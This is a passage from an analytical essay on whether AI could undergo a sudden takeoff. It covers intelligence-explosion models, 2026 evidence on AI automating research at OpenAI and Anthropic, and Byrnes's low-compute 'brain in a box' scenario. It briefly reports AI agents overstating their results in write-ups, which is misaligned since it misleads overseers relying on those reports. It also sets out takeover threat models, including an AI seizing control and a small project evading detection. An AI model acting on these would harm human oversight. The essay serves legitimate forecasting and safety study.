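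They estimated about a 60 percent chance that a software explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance that it would fit in more than ten years of progress. A year of AI progress here includes the usual gains from both more compute and better software. The range for r is wide because there is little evidence, so these percentages are mostly informed judgment.

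### Can AI researchers get around the limits?

A company has to train a new model before it can benefit from many kinds of algorithmic improvement, so three-month training runs would seem to allow only four generations of models a year. Davidson replied that fast progress would make shorter runs worthwhile. If better algorithms had made training 10,000 times more efficient, a company could train for one month instead of three and still get a gain of about 3,300-fold.

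Developers can improve a model without retraining it, for example by giving it better tools and instructions or compressing it to run on fewer chips. Davidson cited research showing that individual changes like these can improve performance in some area more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and sometimes more than a 20-fold increase. Many of these changes depend more on clever ideas than on large experiments, so progress on them could speed up even if chips remained scarce.

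Davidson thought AI researchers could waste much less compute on the remaining experiments. They could look for bugs before starting a run, watch the results constantly, stop as soon as they had learned what they needed, and spend the equivalent of weeks analyzing every result. This would help, but probably only up to a point, because a lab would still have to run some experiments even if it wasted none.

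A stronger reply is that the number of experiments could grow along with labor. The CES formula produces a ceiling because labor grows while experiments stay fixed. An algorithm that halves the compute needed to train a model also halves the compute needed for an experiment with a model of that ability. If each gain in efficiency doubled both the number of AI researchers and the number of experiments, research output would double too, even with σ at 0.5. The ceiling would disappear, and acceleration would again depend on whether r is above 1.

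Better algorithms let the same chips run more useful experiments only if researchers can learn what they need from models of a fixed ability. If every generation needs experiments with the newest and largest models, the same chips can't run more of them. Better algorithms make every model more capable for the compute it uses, but a frontier-size experiment still takes up the same share of the company's hardware. The compute needed for experiments might also fall more slowly than the compute needed to run AI researchers, in which case experiments would limit the speed of research. I think the main disagreement about the compute objection is whether research needs frontier-size experiments, and Whitfill and Wu's two results reflect it.

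The ceiling also depends on where the calculation starts. If a lab had all of today's chips but only one, very slow, researcher, the formula with the same weights would imply that hiring thousands of brilliant colleagues could at most double the lab's output, which is absurd. A real lab with plenty of staff may be closer to the limit, but nobody has measured how close. The formula also treats labor as a single quantity, so it doesn't show what happens when researchers become smarter as well as more numerous.

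Ho and Whitfill are more skeptical. They estimate that algorithmic efficiency has tripled each year while labs' compute grew 3.7-fold and their staff 2.3-fold. With compute weighted at two-thirds, these figures imply an r of about 0.96. If compute for experiments stays fixed and σ is 1, only the third of research effort that comes from labor can grow, which cuts the effective return to about 0.3. Progress would then slow sharply after automation.

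Forethought also lowered its estimates to allow for compute and still considered acceleration more likely than not. Its calculation and Ho and Whitfill's both use an elasticity of 1, so they differ more in the size of the returns than in the form of the model. If algorithms that need less compute also reduce the compute needed for experiments, Ho and Whitfill's effective return rises back to 0.96, almost exactly at the threshold for acceleration.

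### A burst that runs out

An acceleration could also begin and then stop, because Cunningham and colleagues' condition applies to a single moment, and any of its three terms can change as AI improves.

Progress could stall if AI improves only part of the work. Suppose training a model takes two steps that each use half the compute, and AI makes the first 100 times more efficient. The total compute needed falls to 50.5% of the original, so overall efficiency doesn't quite double. Making the first step another 100 times more efficient would add almost nothing, because the second step now uses nearly all the remaining compute. Progress would start again only when AI learned to improve the second step as well.

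Some algorithms are also near a natural limit. Code that already runs at 50 percent of a chip's maximum speed can get at most twice as fast. AI may soon use up gains like these, especially since it does best where a computer can quickly check whether a change worked. In a METR test that Cunningham and colleagues cite, AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small model. They found easy improvements cheaply but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars per run.

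A temporary burst could still be long enough for a sudden takeoff. With r at 0.8, progress slows with every doubling, but the first five doublings in the earlier example would take only about seven months. They would make software 32 times more efficient, which normally takes about three years. Davidson warned in 2023 that software progress might be ten times faster for a while even if it later fizzled out. He estimated that a full year at that speed would improve training efficiency 10,000-fold, nearly comparable to the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

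A sudden takeoff doesn't strictly require self-sustaining acceleration. If superintelligence is only a few doublings beyond AGI, a large enough initial speedup could reach it before diminishing returns slowed progress too much. If it is 30 doublings away, even a large speedup might fade before getting there.

### Fast progress in only some skills

An acceleration could also be limited to the narrow abilities that help with AI research, since only those have to improve for the feedback loop to continue. Cunningham and colleagues model them separately from the broad abilities that matter to the rest of the economy.

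The condition for broad ability to accelerate has an extra term, which measures how the benefit of better algorithms for broad ability changes as the algorithms improve. If that benefit shrinks, the term is negative, and broad ability may not accelerate even when algorithmic efficiency does. This could happen if broad skills need data from the outside world that better code can't replace. Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one.

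*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, found that self-improving AI systems improved most where something reliable could check their work, such as a mathematical proof checker or a set of software tests. The systems' own judgment was the weakest guide. In one study the survey describes, models that revised their literary translations mostly improved fluency, style and terminology, with smaller and less consistent gains in accuracy. Other research found that models asked to correct their reasoning without outside feedback often couldn't, and sometimes made their answers worse.

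Nearly all the systems in the survey improved against a fixed test that people had chosen. Chen and colleagues point out that choosing what is worth testing is a separate problem, which a better checker doesn't solve. An AI that could optimize any measure but couldn't choose good ones would still depend on people for direction. The survey has a large gap, though, because the most advanced systems are inside AI companies, and it can include only what those companies publish.

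AI research is easier to check than most work because researchers can measure whether a model trains faster or scores higher. But a higher benchmark score does not always mean a more useful model, so a company could see rapid progress on its internal tests and much less in real-world use. Such a narrow acceleration would not be a takeoff to superintelligence.

Progress on narrow tasks could still spread to other skills. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of an AI that, while trying to raise its benchmark scores, discovers an algorithm that lets a model learn from very few examples and keep learning after release. A model using this algorithm could pick up messy skills on the job with far less data than today's models need. Broad ability might then rise suddenly, with little earlier sign of the change in the company's products.

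## How much AI research AI systems now do

AI can speed up its own development only by doing useful research, so the most direct evidence about a takeoff on fixed hardware comes from inside AI companies. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published figures on how much of their work AI does, and outside researchers tested AI systems on research problems.

### OpenAI's count of finished tasks

OpenAI's researchers hand much of their work to coding agents, AI systems that can write and run code for hours. In November 2026 OpenAI estimated that, on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share the agents finished without human help rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). On four-to-eight-hour tasks, it rose from 13 to 35 percent.

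Part of the gain may come from researchers learning which jobs agents handle well and delegating only those, which would raise the success rate even if the model stayed the same. If researchers instead delegate harder jobs, the rate will understate the agents' improvement. OpenAI warned that the figures don't isolate changes in capability. For similar estimates in September, OpenAI had an AI classifier judge each session and left out those with uncertain outcomes, which would overstate the success rate if failures are harder to recognize than successes.

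Success also depended on the type of work. Between August 1 and October 18, agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but at only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. Engineers can test serving code too, so the common explanation for such gaps, how quickly AI can check its results, doesn't fit this one very well.

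People still direct much of the work. Over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that succeeded in the six months before the September report needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote. OpenAI says it has reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction.

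Agents that finish 46 percent of delegated tasks are doing much less than 46 percent of the research. Even if they did 46 percent of all research work instantly, the other 54 percent would take as long as before, so research would go only about 1.9 times as fast (1/0.54). Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Anthropic has already run into it, because its engineers now produce so much code that human review has become a bottleneck.

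OpenAI also surveyed its staff, and the median respondent said they would give up 40 percent of their team's headcount, or 30 percent of its compute, to keep frontier agents. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) adds that 101 people answered and that the trade was for three months of access. If six people with agents can do the work of ten without them, agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive, far below the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported.

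The two answers together also give a rough idea of how much compute matters. Suppose research output depends on people and compute, halving both halves output, and the elasticity of substitution between them is 1. Losing 40 percent of the people then reduces output as much as losing 30 percent of the compute if compute's weight is about 59 percent, close to the two-thirds that Ho and Whitfill used. With these weights, agents raise a team's total research output by only about 23 percent. Answers to hypothetical questions are a weak basis for this calculation, but it shows how a large gain for each researcher can become a small gain in total output.

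### Anthropic's code, experiments and research decisions

By May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code added to the company's codebase. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

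In July, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, estimated that the extra code could mean researchers were producing more than twice as much value, or 2.33 to 2.66 times as much if AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code. But AI may also use more lines than a person would for the same function. And it may make people 20 times faster at writing code that nobody would have bothered to write before and that is only 5 to 20 percent as valuable as normal code.

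Staff surveys have similar problems. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* criticizes Anthropic for not reporting basic details of its survey, such as the question asked and how long people spent answering it. In May, METR (2026) had criticized a survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report for its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

Anthropic's tests of Claude on fixed goals give clearer results. The company gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup. The size of the speedup depends on how inefficient the original code was, so these results don't imply a 52-fold gain on code that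 experts have already tuned.

In another project, Claude agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Anthropic scored the results on a scale where 0 is the weak supervisor's own performance and 100 is the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23 in about a week. The agents designed their own experiments and reached 97, using 800 hours of agent time and about $18,000 of compute. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the method did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

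Anthropic also compared Claude's research decisions with those of its researchers. It collected 129 moments from real work when a researcher had taken a detour, showed Claude only what had happened before, and asked for the next step. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged which choice was better. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, beat the human choice 51 percent of the time. Mythos Preview did so 64 percent of the time in April 2026.

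At these moments the human choice could have been better, so almost any sensible alternative would look good. At 127 other moments, where the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time. If researchers go wrong at one decision in ten, these figures imply that the model's suggestion would be better about 24 percent of the time. For it to be better half the time, researchers would have to go wrong at about two-thirds of decisions. The rise from 51 to 64 percent is still meaningful, because every model faced the same moments.

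A later Anthropic measurement, which covers a wider range of work, found that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February, according to The Rundown AI. These shares are weighted by human working time. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervised. Claude supplied some of the ratings of its own work.

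### Anthropic's models improve twice as fast

Staff can hand a quarter of their work to AI without progress getting much faster, if the remaining work sets the pace. METR tried to measure progress directly. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic between August and October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and AI use.

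METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving on a capability index 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analyzing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4.

METR tentatively guesses that AI assistance causes about 80 percent of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. However, training is only one use of compute. Anthropic's spending on compute roughly tripled between the first and third quarters of 2026, and the company could use the extra chips for experiments and running agents. METR's result is therefore good evidence that AI is speeding up AI research, but it doesn't show that progress would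 keep accelerating if the supply of chips stopped growing.

The measured speed is also much slower than the more dramatic forecasts require. To make ten years of earlier progress in one year, Anthropic would have to move about five times as fast as it does now. The index relies mostly on tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier work may be slower.

### Inventing a method is harder than tuning one

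A takeoff on existing chips would probably need new learning methods as well as faster code. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published in October 2026, Epoch AI tested whether models can invent such methods. Two models tried to match a training method that people had recently found and that the models had never seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better, but they already had information about the method.

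Fable 5's score may understate what Anthropic's technology can do, because the company deliberately limited that model's abilities in frontier AI research. The AI company Prime Intellect found a similar shortage of new ideas on an optimization task. It ran 18 models 153 times, for up to eight days on eight H200 chips, without internet access. The models differed greatly in how they chose experiments and interpreted noisy results, but the components of every winning solution resembled published ones.

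*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can handle a research question that has no score to maximize. The researchers gave the central question of each of two unpublished papers to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. One question was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data given to a certain kind of model no longer resembles its training data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for its own model use and separate credit for GPUs. The papers' original authors then graded the results as if reviewing for a leading conference.

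The agents did all the engineering. They repaired broken GPU setups, ran hundreds of experiments and checked them for robustness. But the authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents started with reasonable hypotheses, much like the authors' own, but dropped the ambitious ones after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. The other concluded from its failed tests that no solution of the kind it wanted existed, and one reviewer called that conclusion "a huge leap".

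Both agents could ask AI reviewers for criticism. In about fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it found many of the flaws that the human experts later raised. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They stopped with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them. Some of the study's core team, which includes Narayanan, were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, and they disclosed this. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures, so the problem probably isn't limited to one model. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), by another group, reports a similar weakness. Its agent chose its own questions and wrote five complete papers, but AI reviewers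 rated the papers low on novelty and generality.

The agents seem to lack judgment about which results matter and when to start again, and it is unclear how long this will last. If AI reviewers can reliably tell good research from bad, a company could train agents on their verdicts, much as it now trains them on software tests. The agents' research judgment might then improve quickly without more chips. Kirgis and colleagues couldn't tell whether their AI reviewers had this ability, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well.

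Newer models show signs of improvement. OpenAI staff credited people with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that their advantage in ideas would last. AI has also produced original results in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof, but checking still takes work. OpenAI released a set of AI-generated results on October 6, and the next day withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others.

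### The first improvements are the cheapest

A company could try to speed up its research by running more AI agents on the chips it already has. How much this would help depends on how quickly the agents run out of improvements they can find. METR studies this with the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set level as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. By April 2026, the contest's organizers had credited four recent entries to AI agents, according to METR (2026).

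In July METR (2026) proposed measuring agents by their "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people start to produce more improvement than agents for the same money. Agents find the easy improvements cheaply, so they achieve more on small budgets, but their progress levels off sooner as spending rises.

METR estimated that each further 1 percent improvement in the speedrun costs very roughly $2,500 in human labor. At that rate, halving the training time would take 69 successive cuts of 1 percent and cost about $170,000. The agents in the METR test that Cunningham and colleagues cite stalled after a few thousand dollars per run, so spending a hundred times as much on them might achieve very little more.

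This is a good argument against a takeoff that relies on running more of today's agents, but it is weaker against one that starts with a better model, because each new model can move the horizon. If a model kept finding improvements more cheaply than people at every budget, its owner could increase its research effort just by reassigning chips. Another limitation, which The Decoder points out, is that METR tested agents working alone. In practice, researchers choose when to use agents, so a mixed team should do better than either people or agents alone.

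### How much compute the agents used

The agents in these experiments needed little hardware. Prime Intellect's 153 runs took at most 235,000 chip-hours, about as much computing as OpenAI's 1.7 million H100-equivalents could do in eight minutes. Anthropic's supervision project cost $18,000, which would be too small to notice in the company's accounts.

Everyday use inside a company is much larger. In October, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at customer prices, and those at the 90th percentile used $23,000. The average must have been at least $3,200, because a tenth of researchers used $23,000 or more and another four-tenths used at least $2,400. A thousand researchers would therefore use at least $3.2 million a day. OpenAI committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, or $137 million a day, so their use would be at least 2.4 percent of that at customer prices.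 The true share could be well above this minimum if the heaviest users far exceeded $23,000, although the agents cost OpenAI less than it charges customers.

These agents ran for an average of 45 hours a day per researcher, equivalent to about two agents working around the clock. If they used 5 percent of OpenAI's compute, the company could run ten times as many by giving them 50 percent, leaving less for experiments and customers.

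This spare capacity may not last long. The median researcher's use, measured in dollars, rose 62 percent between September and October, and at that rate it would grow tenfold in less than five months. Some of the rise came from a switch to more expensive models, so the number of agents grew more slowly. But the more compute agents use in normal operation, the less a company can gain by suddenly giving them more.

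### Forecasts of what comes next

In June 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Marina Favaro described three possible futures in *When AI builds itself*. In the first, progress stalls, which they didn't think was likely. In the second, AI does most of the development work while people choose directions and judge results. Clark and Favaro wrote that "we're likely heading into this scenario". They called the third, in which AI systems design their own successors, "plausible" and gave no date for it. They expected that by the end of 2026 AI could handle tasks that take a skilled person days, and that in 2027 it could handle tasks that take weeks.

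OpenAI's September report sets a goal of "creating an automated AI researcher by March of 2028". That researcher would work under human supervision. METR's November assessment found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research at Anthropic from accelerating further over the next year. An older METR study, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, noted that if trends held, agents might match people on challenging months-long research projects "in under a decade".

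Even experts find it hard to forecast what agents can do now. Before Kirgis and colleagues ran their experiment, twelve of their collaborators gave a median forecast of a 30 percent chance that a paper would earn at least a weak accept. Nine of the eleven who answered a question about engineering expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix, yet the agents resolved all but one. The collaborators knew the exact setup and were predicting only days or weeks ahead. Forecasts of a takeoff years away should have wider error bars than most people give them.

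### What outsiders could have known

Outsiders can gather some of this evidence without help from AI companies. Anyone can follow the NanoGPT contest or pay to test a public model, as Kirgis and colleagues did. Epoch AI found a clear acceleration in three of four public measures of AI capability, beginning around the release of the first reasoning models in 2024. But test scores alone don't show whether the acceleration came from more compute, better training data, or AI doing the research, and only the last of these would be self-reinforcing.

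Outsiders could not have worked out how often OpenAI's agents succeed, how much its researchers spend on them, or what share of Anthropic's research Claude leads. Even product documents can omit this kind of information. The Decoder reported that OpenAI announced in July that GPT-5.6 Sol had done some of a smaller model's training after a fairly vague prompt. Kirgis and colleagues point out that OpenAI's 81-page safety report on the new models, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), does not mention Sol's role in training the smaller model, Luna. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* does state that none of the models reached the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

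The public version of Anthropic's August risk report described the speedup from AI as "not yet by a factor of 2". But according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR's reviewers agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

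METR's staff could read the private version, but they could not publish everything they learned from their visit. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the staff had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to withhold information that could speed up other AI developers. This reason is sensible, and it will apply more strongly as the discoveries become more important. A method that made AI research ten times faster would be a very strong warning of a takeoff, but its owner would especially want to keep it from competitors.

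## A new learning method that needs little compute

The first premise, that very capable AI needs large amounts of compute, data and capital, would be false if a dozen people with a rack of chips could find a learning method that reaches superintelligence on ordinary equipment. METR's staff knew to visit Anthropic because it was already one of the largest AI companies in the world, but they would have had no reason to visit such a small group. Most people working on AI today think such a discovery is very unlikely, but it was once a common picture of how a takeoff would happen.

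### Architecture or content?

In 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated on a shared blog whether one small project could overtake the rest of the world. Hanson's *AI Go Foom* (2008) begins by summarizing the view he opposed. In that view, an AI can rewrite its own code, so it improves faster as it gets smarter, and a single computer could go in a few days from below human intelligence to being smart enough to take over the world.

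In his post *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky expected a well-designed mind to do more than a human mind with less data and fewer computing operations. He thought a few programmers could teach it at first, and that it could later learn from data on computer networks. In his view, intelligence depended mostly on architecture, meaning a small number of deep insights into how to learn, and it was the ability to learn many things rather than existing knowledge of them.

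Hanson thought ability came mostly from content, the many small pieces of knowledge a system accumulates. He wrote that getting human-level intelligence by "feeding raw data into the right math-inspired architecture" was "pure fantasy", because cells, ecosystems and developed economies all need a lot of good content as well as good structure. He argued that farming began when people had learned enough about plants and animals to live in one place, not because of a new way of thinking. Yudkowsky replied that farming mattered because it supported a hundred times as many brains.

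Hanson was therefore sympathetic to Cyc, a project that has spent decades entering common-sense facts into a database by hand. The project now claims to have 25 million, according to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*. Yudkowsky asked whether a human baby isn't an example of the right architecture learning from raw data. Hanson answered that a baby's genes determine which patterns it looks for, and that parents then direct its attention and tell it a great deal. An AI would also need a way to inherit large parts of what humanity already knows.

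They also disagreed about whether improvements would spread from one AI to another. Yudkowsky argued that two AIs that each formed their own concept of an apple would in effect be thinking in different languages, so each would find it easier to improve itself than to trade improvements with the other. Hanson replied that new technologies start out in many incompatible styles and then settle on standards, after which loners who start from scratch rarely beat groups that share their work.

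Hanson pointed out that if a takeoff lasted two years and people noticed the AI after one, they would have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secret for two years is difficult but "hardly unheard-of".

Language models have proved both Hanson and Yudkowsky partly wrong. Feeding raw text into a general architecture worked far better than Hanson expected, and nobody needed Cyc. But the text was itself a store of human content, and developers needed huge amounts of it. The leading projects are also much larger than Yudkowsky imagined. In another post from the debate, he mocked the plan of buying a computer as powerful as a brain and running the best neural networks on it, which is roughly what AI companies went on to do. Improvements have also spread between companies. Nearly all the leading ones use transformers, for example. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff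 Speeds* describes Christiano as having taken over Hanson's side of the argument.

All of this is evidence about language models. It leaves open how much compute a different kind of learning would need.

### The brain as proof that it can be done

*Tracing the steps* links the scenario Yudkowsky described in 2011 to the phrase "a brain in a box in a basement". Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, used the phrase in the subtitle of *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), where he argues that something like this scenario is still the most likely future.

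By Byrnes's standard, an AGI should be able to write a business plan, found a company and build it to a billion dollars of yearly revenue with no human help. Groups of people do this, so some algorithm can too. He believes language models never will, however much training and however many tools developers add, but he doesn't argue for this in the essay.

Byrnes's main evidence that a better algorithm exists is the human cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. It consists of about 100 million similar units, each with roughly six layers of cells. He thinks it is more or less a single learning algorithm that starts out random and learns nearly everything it knows. The instructions for building it must fit in the human genome, which holds less than a gigabyte and also has to describe the rest of the body. Human brains also had little time to evolve after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.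 Yet people with this design invented farming, science and rockets, none of which our ancestors needed on the savannah. Neuroscientists have dozens of theories of what the layers do, but nobody has turned one into a program that can do what a cortex does.

Byrnes thinks language models get most of their ability by imitating human text, which makes them useful early but limits them to something close to what humans already know. People can learn without a finished example to copy. For example, deaf children in Nicaragua who grew up without a grammatical language created one, now called Nicaraguan Sign Language. Byrnes doubts that a language model trained without any grammatical text would do the same.

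People also learn language from much less data than AI models do. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by the early teens, while developers train frontier models on more than ten trillion word fragments, about 100,000 times as many. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because children also learn a great deal from sight, touch and movement. Even so, intelligence probably does not need all the text on the internet.

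### Thirty person-years to superintelligence

The brain shows that an efficient learning method is possible, but a sudden takeoff also requires people to get from a weak version of the method to superintelligence quickly. Byrnes guesses that this would take between 0 and 30 person-years of research after the new method's first impressive result. Sixty people could do 30 person-years of work in six months. He says the *AI 2027* scenario allows millions of person-years for the same progress.

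Byrnes thinks most of the work comes before that first result. A language model can sound knowledgeable early because it copies people who are. A system that doesn't copy has to build up its own understanding, so by the time it can do intellectual work that language models can't, it already has nearly everything it needs. Byrnes compares such a system to AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself. Getting a program like that to the level of a skilled player takes a lot of work, but making it far better than any human after that takes little more than further training.

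Developers could then improve on the brain in ways evolution couldn't, by adding more artificial neurons, running the system faster, copying it, and combining what the copies had learned. If they got stuck on a detail, they could search about 100,000 existing papers on how the brain works, which would make much more sense to someone who understood the overall design.

Byrnes expects it to take between zero and two years to get from a method that is clearly relevant to AGI to superintelligence. At the low end, a single training run would pass both points, perhaps in the same week. The high end is longer than the year or so that counts as a sudden takeoff.

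Byrnes's scenario doesn't depend on recursive self-improvement. Bostrom's fraction divides the effort going into improving AI by the difficulty of improving it. Most people who expect a fast takeoff think AI systems that do AI research will make that effort enormous. Byrnes thinks the difficulty will be small enough that ordinary human effort will do. AI systems that were good at AI research would speed up the transition only when it was nearly over.

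The takeoff would be local for similar reasons. A group that needs little compute doesn't have to sell anything to pay for more. Its engineers would also gain more by improving the system than by turning it into a product, since there would be many obvious improvements. Byrnes therefore expects superintelligence to arrive before the new kind of AI has any customers, in a world that otherwise looks much like today's. If the transition takes six months, a competitor six months behind would be too late. The takeoff would stay local only if the group kept its method private, because Byrnes also thinks tens of thousands of groups around the world could repeat the work once they knew how.

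### The price of a human lifetime of computing

Byrnes guesses that AI could match a human's ability and speed on roughly one consumer gaming graphics card, and that developers could train it on one too, though training might take many months. He expects them to use around ten H100s in practice. He puts the training compute at a thousandth of what developers were using for language models in 2022. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, so a thousandth of that would be about 2 × 10^22.

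A comment on the essay estimates that 3 × 10^23 operations, a rough figure for a human lifetime, would cost about $200,000 in 2025. This seems reasonable, since an H100 running at 40 percent of its rated 8-bit speed would need about 105,000 hours, which works out to $1.90 an hour. At that price, Byrnes's training run would cost about $13,000, and ten H100s could finish it in a month.

The compute used in a lifetime of learning depends mostly on how much computing the brain does per second. The table uses Carlsmith's and Hotz's estimates of that rate and counts 30 years of learning.

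| Brain's operations per second | Operations in 30 years | Cost at the 2025 price | Lifetimes that equal Grok 4's training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 (bottom of Carlsmith's range) | 9.5 × 10^21 | $6,300 | 53,000 |
| 10^15 (Carlsmith) | 9.5 × 10^23 | $630,000 | 530 |
| 2 × 10^16 (Hotz) | 1.9 × 10^25 | $13 million | 26 |
| 10^17 (top of Carlsmith's range) | 9.5 × 10^25 | $63 million | 5 |

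Many individuals could pay for the compute in the first row, and thousands of startups and university laboratories could pay for the amount in the second. A well-funded startup could afford even the amount in the last row by renting about 15,000 H100s for three months. None of these would require building a data center.

Byrnes's 2 × 10^22 operations would equal 30 years of learning only if the brain did about 2 × 10^13 operations per second, which is near the bottom of Carlsmith's range. He could still be right with a higher figure if developers could leave out much of a human childhood without losing needed learning. He expects them to save time by removing human inefficiencies and running many experiences in parallel. To fit 20 years into the two weeks he has in mind, these measures would have to make learning about 500 times as fast.

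A successful run is also only part of the cost. At OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai, final training runs took between a tenth and a quarter of research compute. If the same were true here, the research compute behind a $630,000 run would cost about $2.5 million to $6.3 million in total. The comment predicts that a lifetime of compute will cost about $30,000 by 2030, but the price of renting GPUs rose in early 2026.

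Counting operations may also be the wrong way to compare chips with brains. Another commenter points out that the brain sends signals along a vast number of connections, many of them long, and that chips are much worse at moving data than at arithmetic. The commenter cites an estimate that matching one brain would take 5,000 modern GPUs, but the estimate came from OpenAI's model o3 and nobody had checked it. If it were right, running one human-level AI would cost about $80 million a year. That is too much for someone working in a basement, but plenty of companies could afford it without anyone noticing new construction.

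Ten H100s would be almost impossible to find. Including cooling, they use about as much electricity as a dozen American homes, and they are one two-millionth of the chips sold by the end of 2025. Byrnes thinks that knowing where all the giant data centers are, and even what code they run, would help only a little.

### If it exists, why has nobody found it?

One objection is that someone should have found an easy way to build something so valuable by now. Byrnes concedes that technologies with huge profit potential rarely make sudden leaps that could have happened many years earlier, but he gives a few exceptions, including wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and the redesigned "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025. He also says that statisticians were confused for decades about how to infer causes from data, until Judea Pearl and others provided a simple framework.

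Wheeled suitcases are weak evidence, because nobody was spending billions of dollars to invent them. AI companies have spent far more than that, and compute has not been the obstacle for the largest of them. OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020 with about 3 × 10^23 operations, so for at least six years leading companies have been able to afford as much compute as a human brain uses in a lifetime. Many smaller groups can now afford it too. Byrnes can reply that almost all the money went into language models and similar systems, and that neuroscientists have looked for the brain's method without finding it.

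Byrnes's best-known example was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. No one had proved it, despite a million-dollar prize. Byrnes said he didn't know whether billions of dollars would have produced a proof, or whether the proof had to be complicated just because it was hard to find.

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis found with the company's AI, Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof first appeared as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. A version of 76,000 lines followed within five days, and Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* confirms both. That more than 200-fold reduction fits Byrnes's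 view that the first route to an answer can look much more complicated than it has to be. But a 76,000-line proof is not obviously simple, and line count is a poor measure of how many new ideas a proof contains.

The proof supports his narrower point that able people can fail to solve a problem for more than a century even though it has an answer. But it counts against his view that language models, like search engines and programming tools, are useful aids that would never become independent researchers. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes Alpöge, who guided the approach, as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

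The proof doesn't refute Byrnes's central claim, though. In mathematics, an AI can have a computer check each step, but no such checker exists for founding a company. Byrnes always defined AGI by tasks like running a business for five years, and a system could be superhuman at proofs and still be unable to do them.

It does make AI more likely to find the new method, if there is one. Byrnes disagreed with this prediction in 2025 but added that he wasn't sure he cared, because the dangerous period would begin after the discovery either way. But who makes the discovery matters a great deal for whether there is a visible buildup. A company like Anthropic would have more than a million chips to use it on immediately. Outsiders would have watched that company grow for years, so the takeoff would come from a project they already knew about, though they might still get no warning of the method.

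### Would a weaker version come first?

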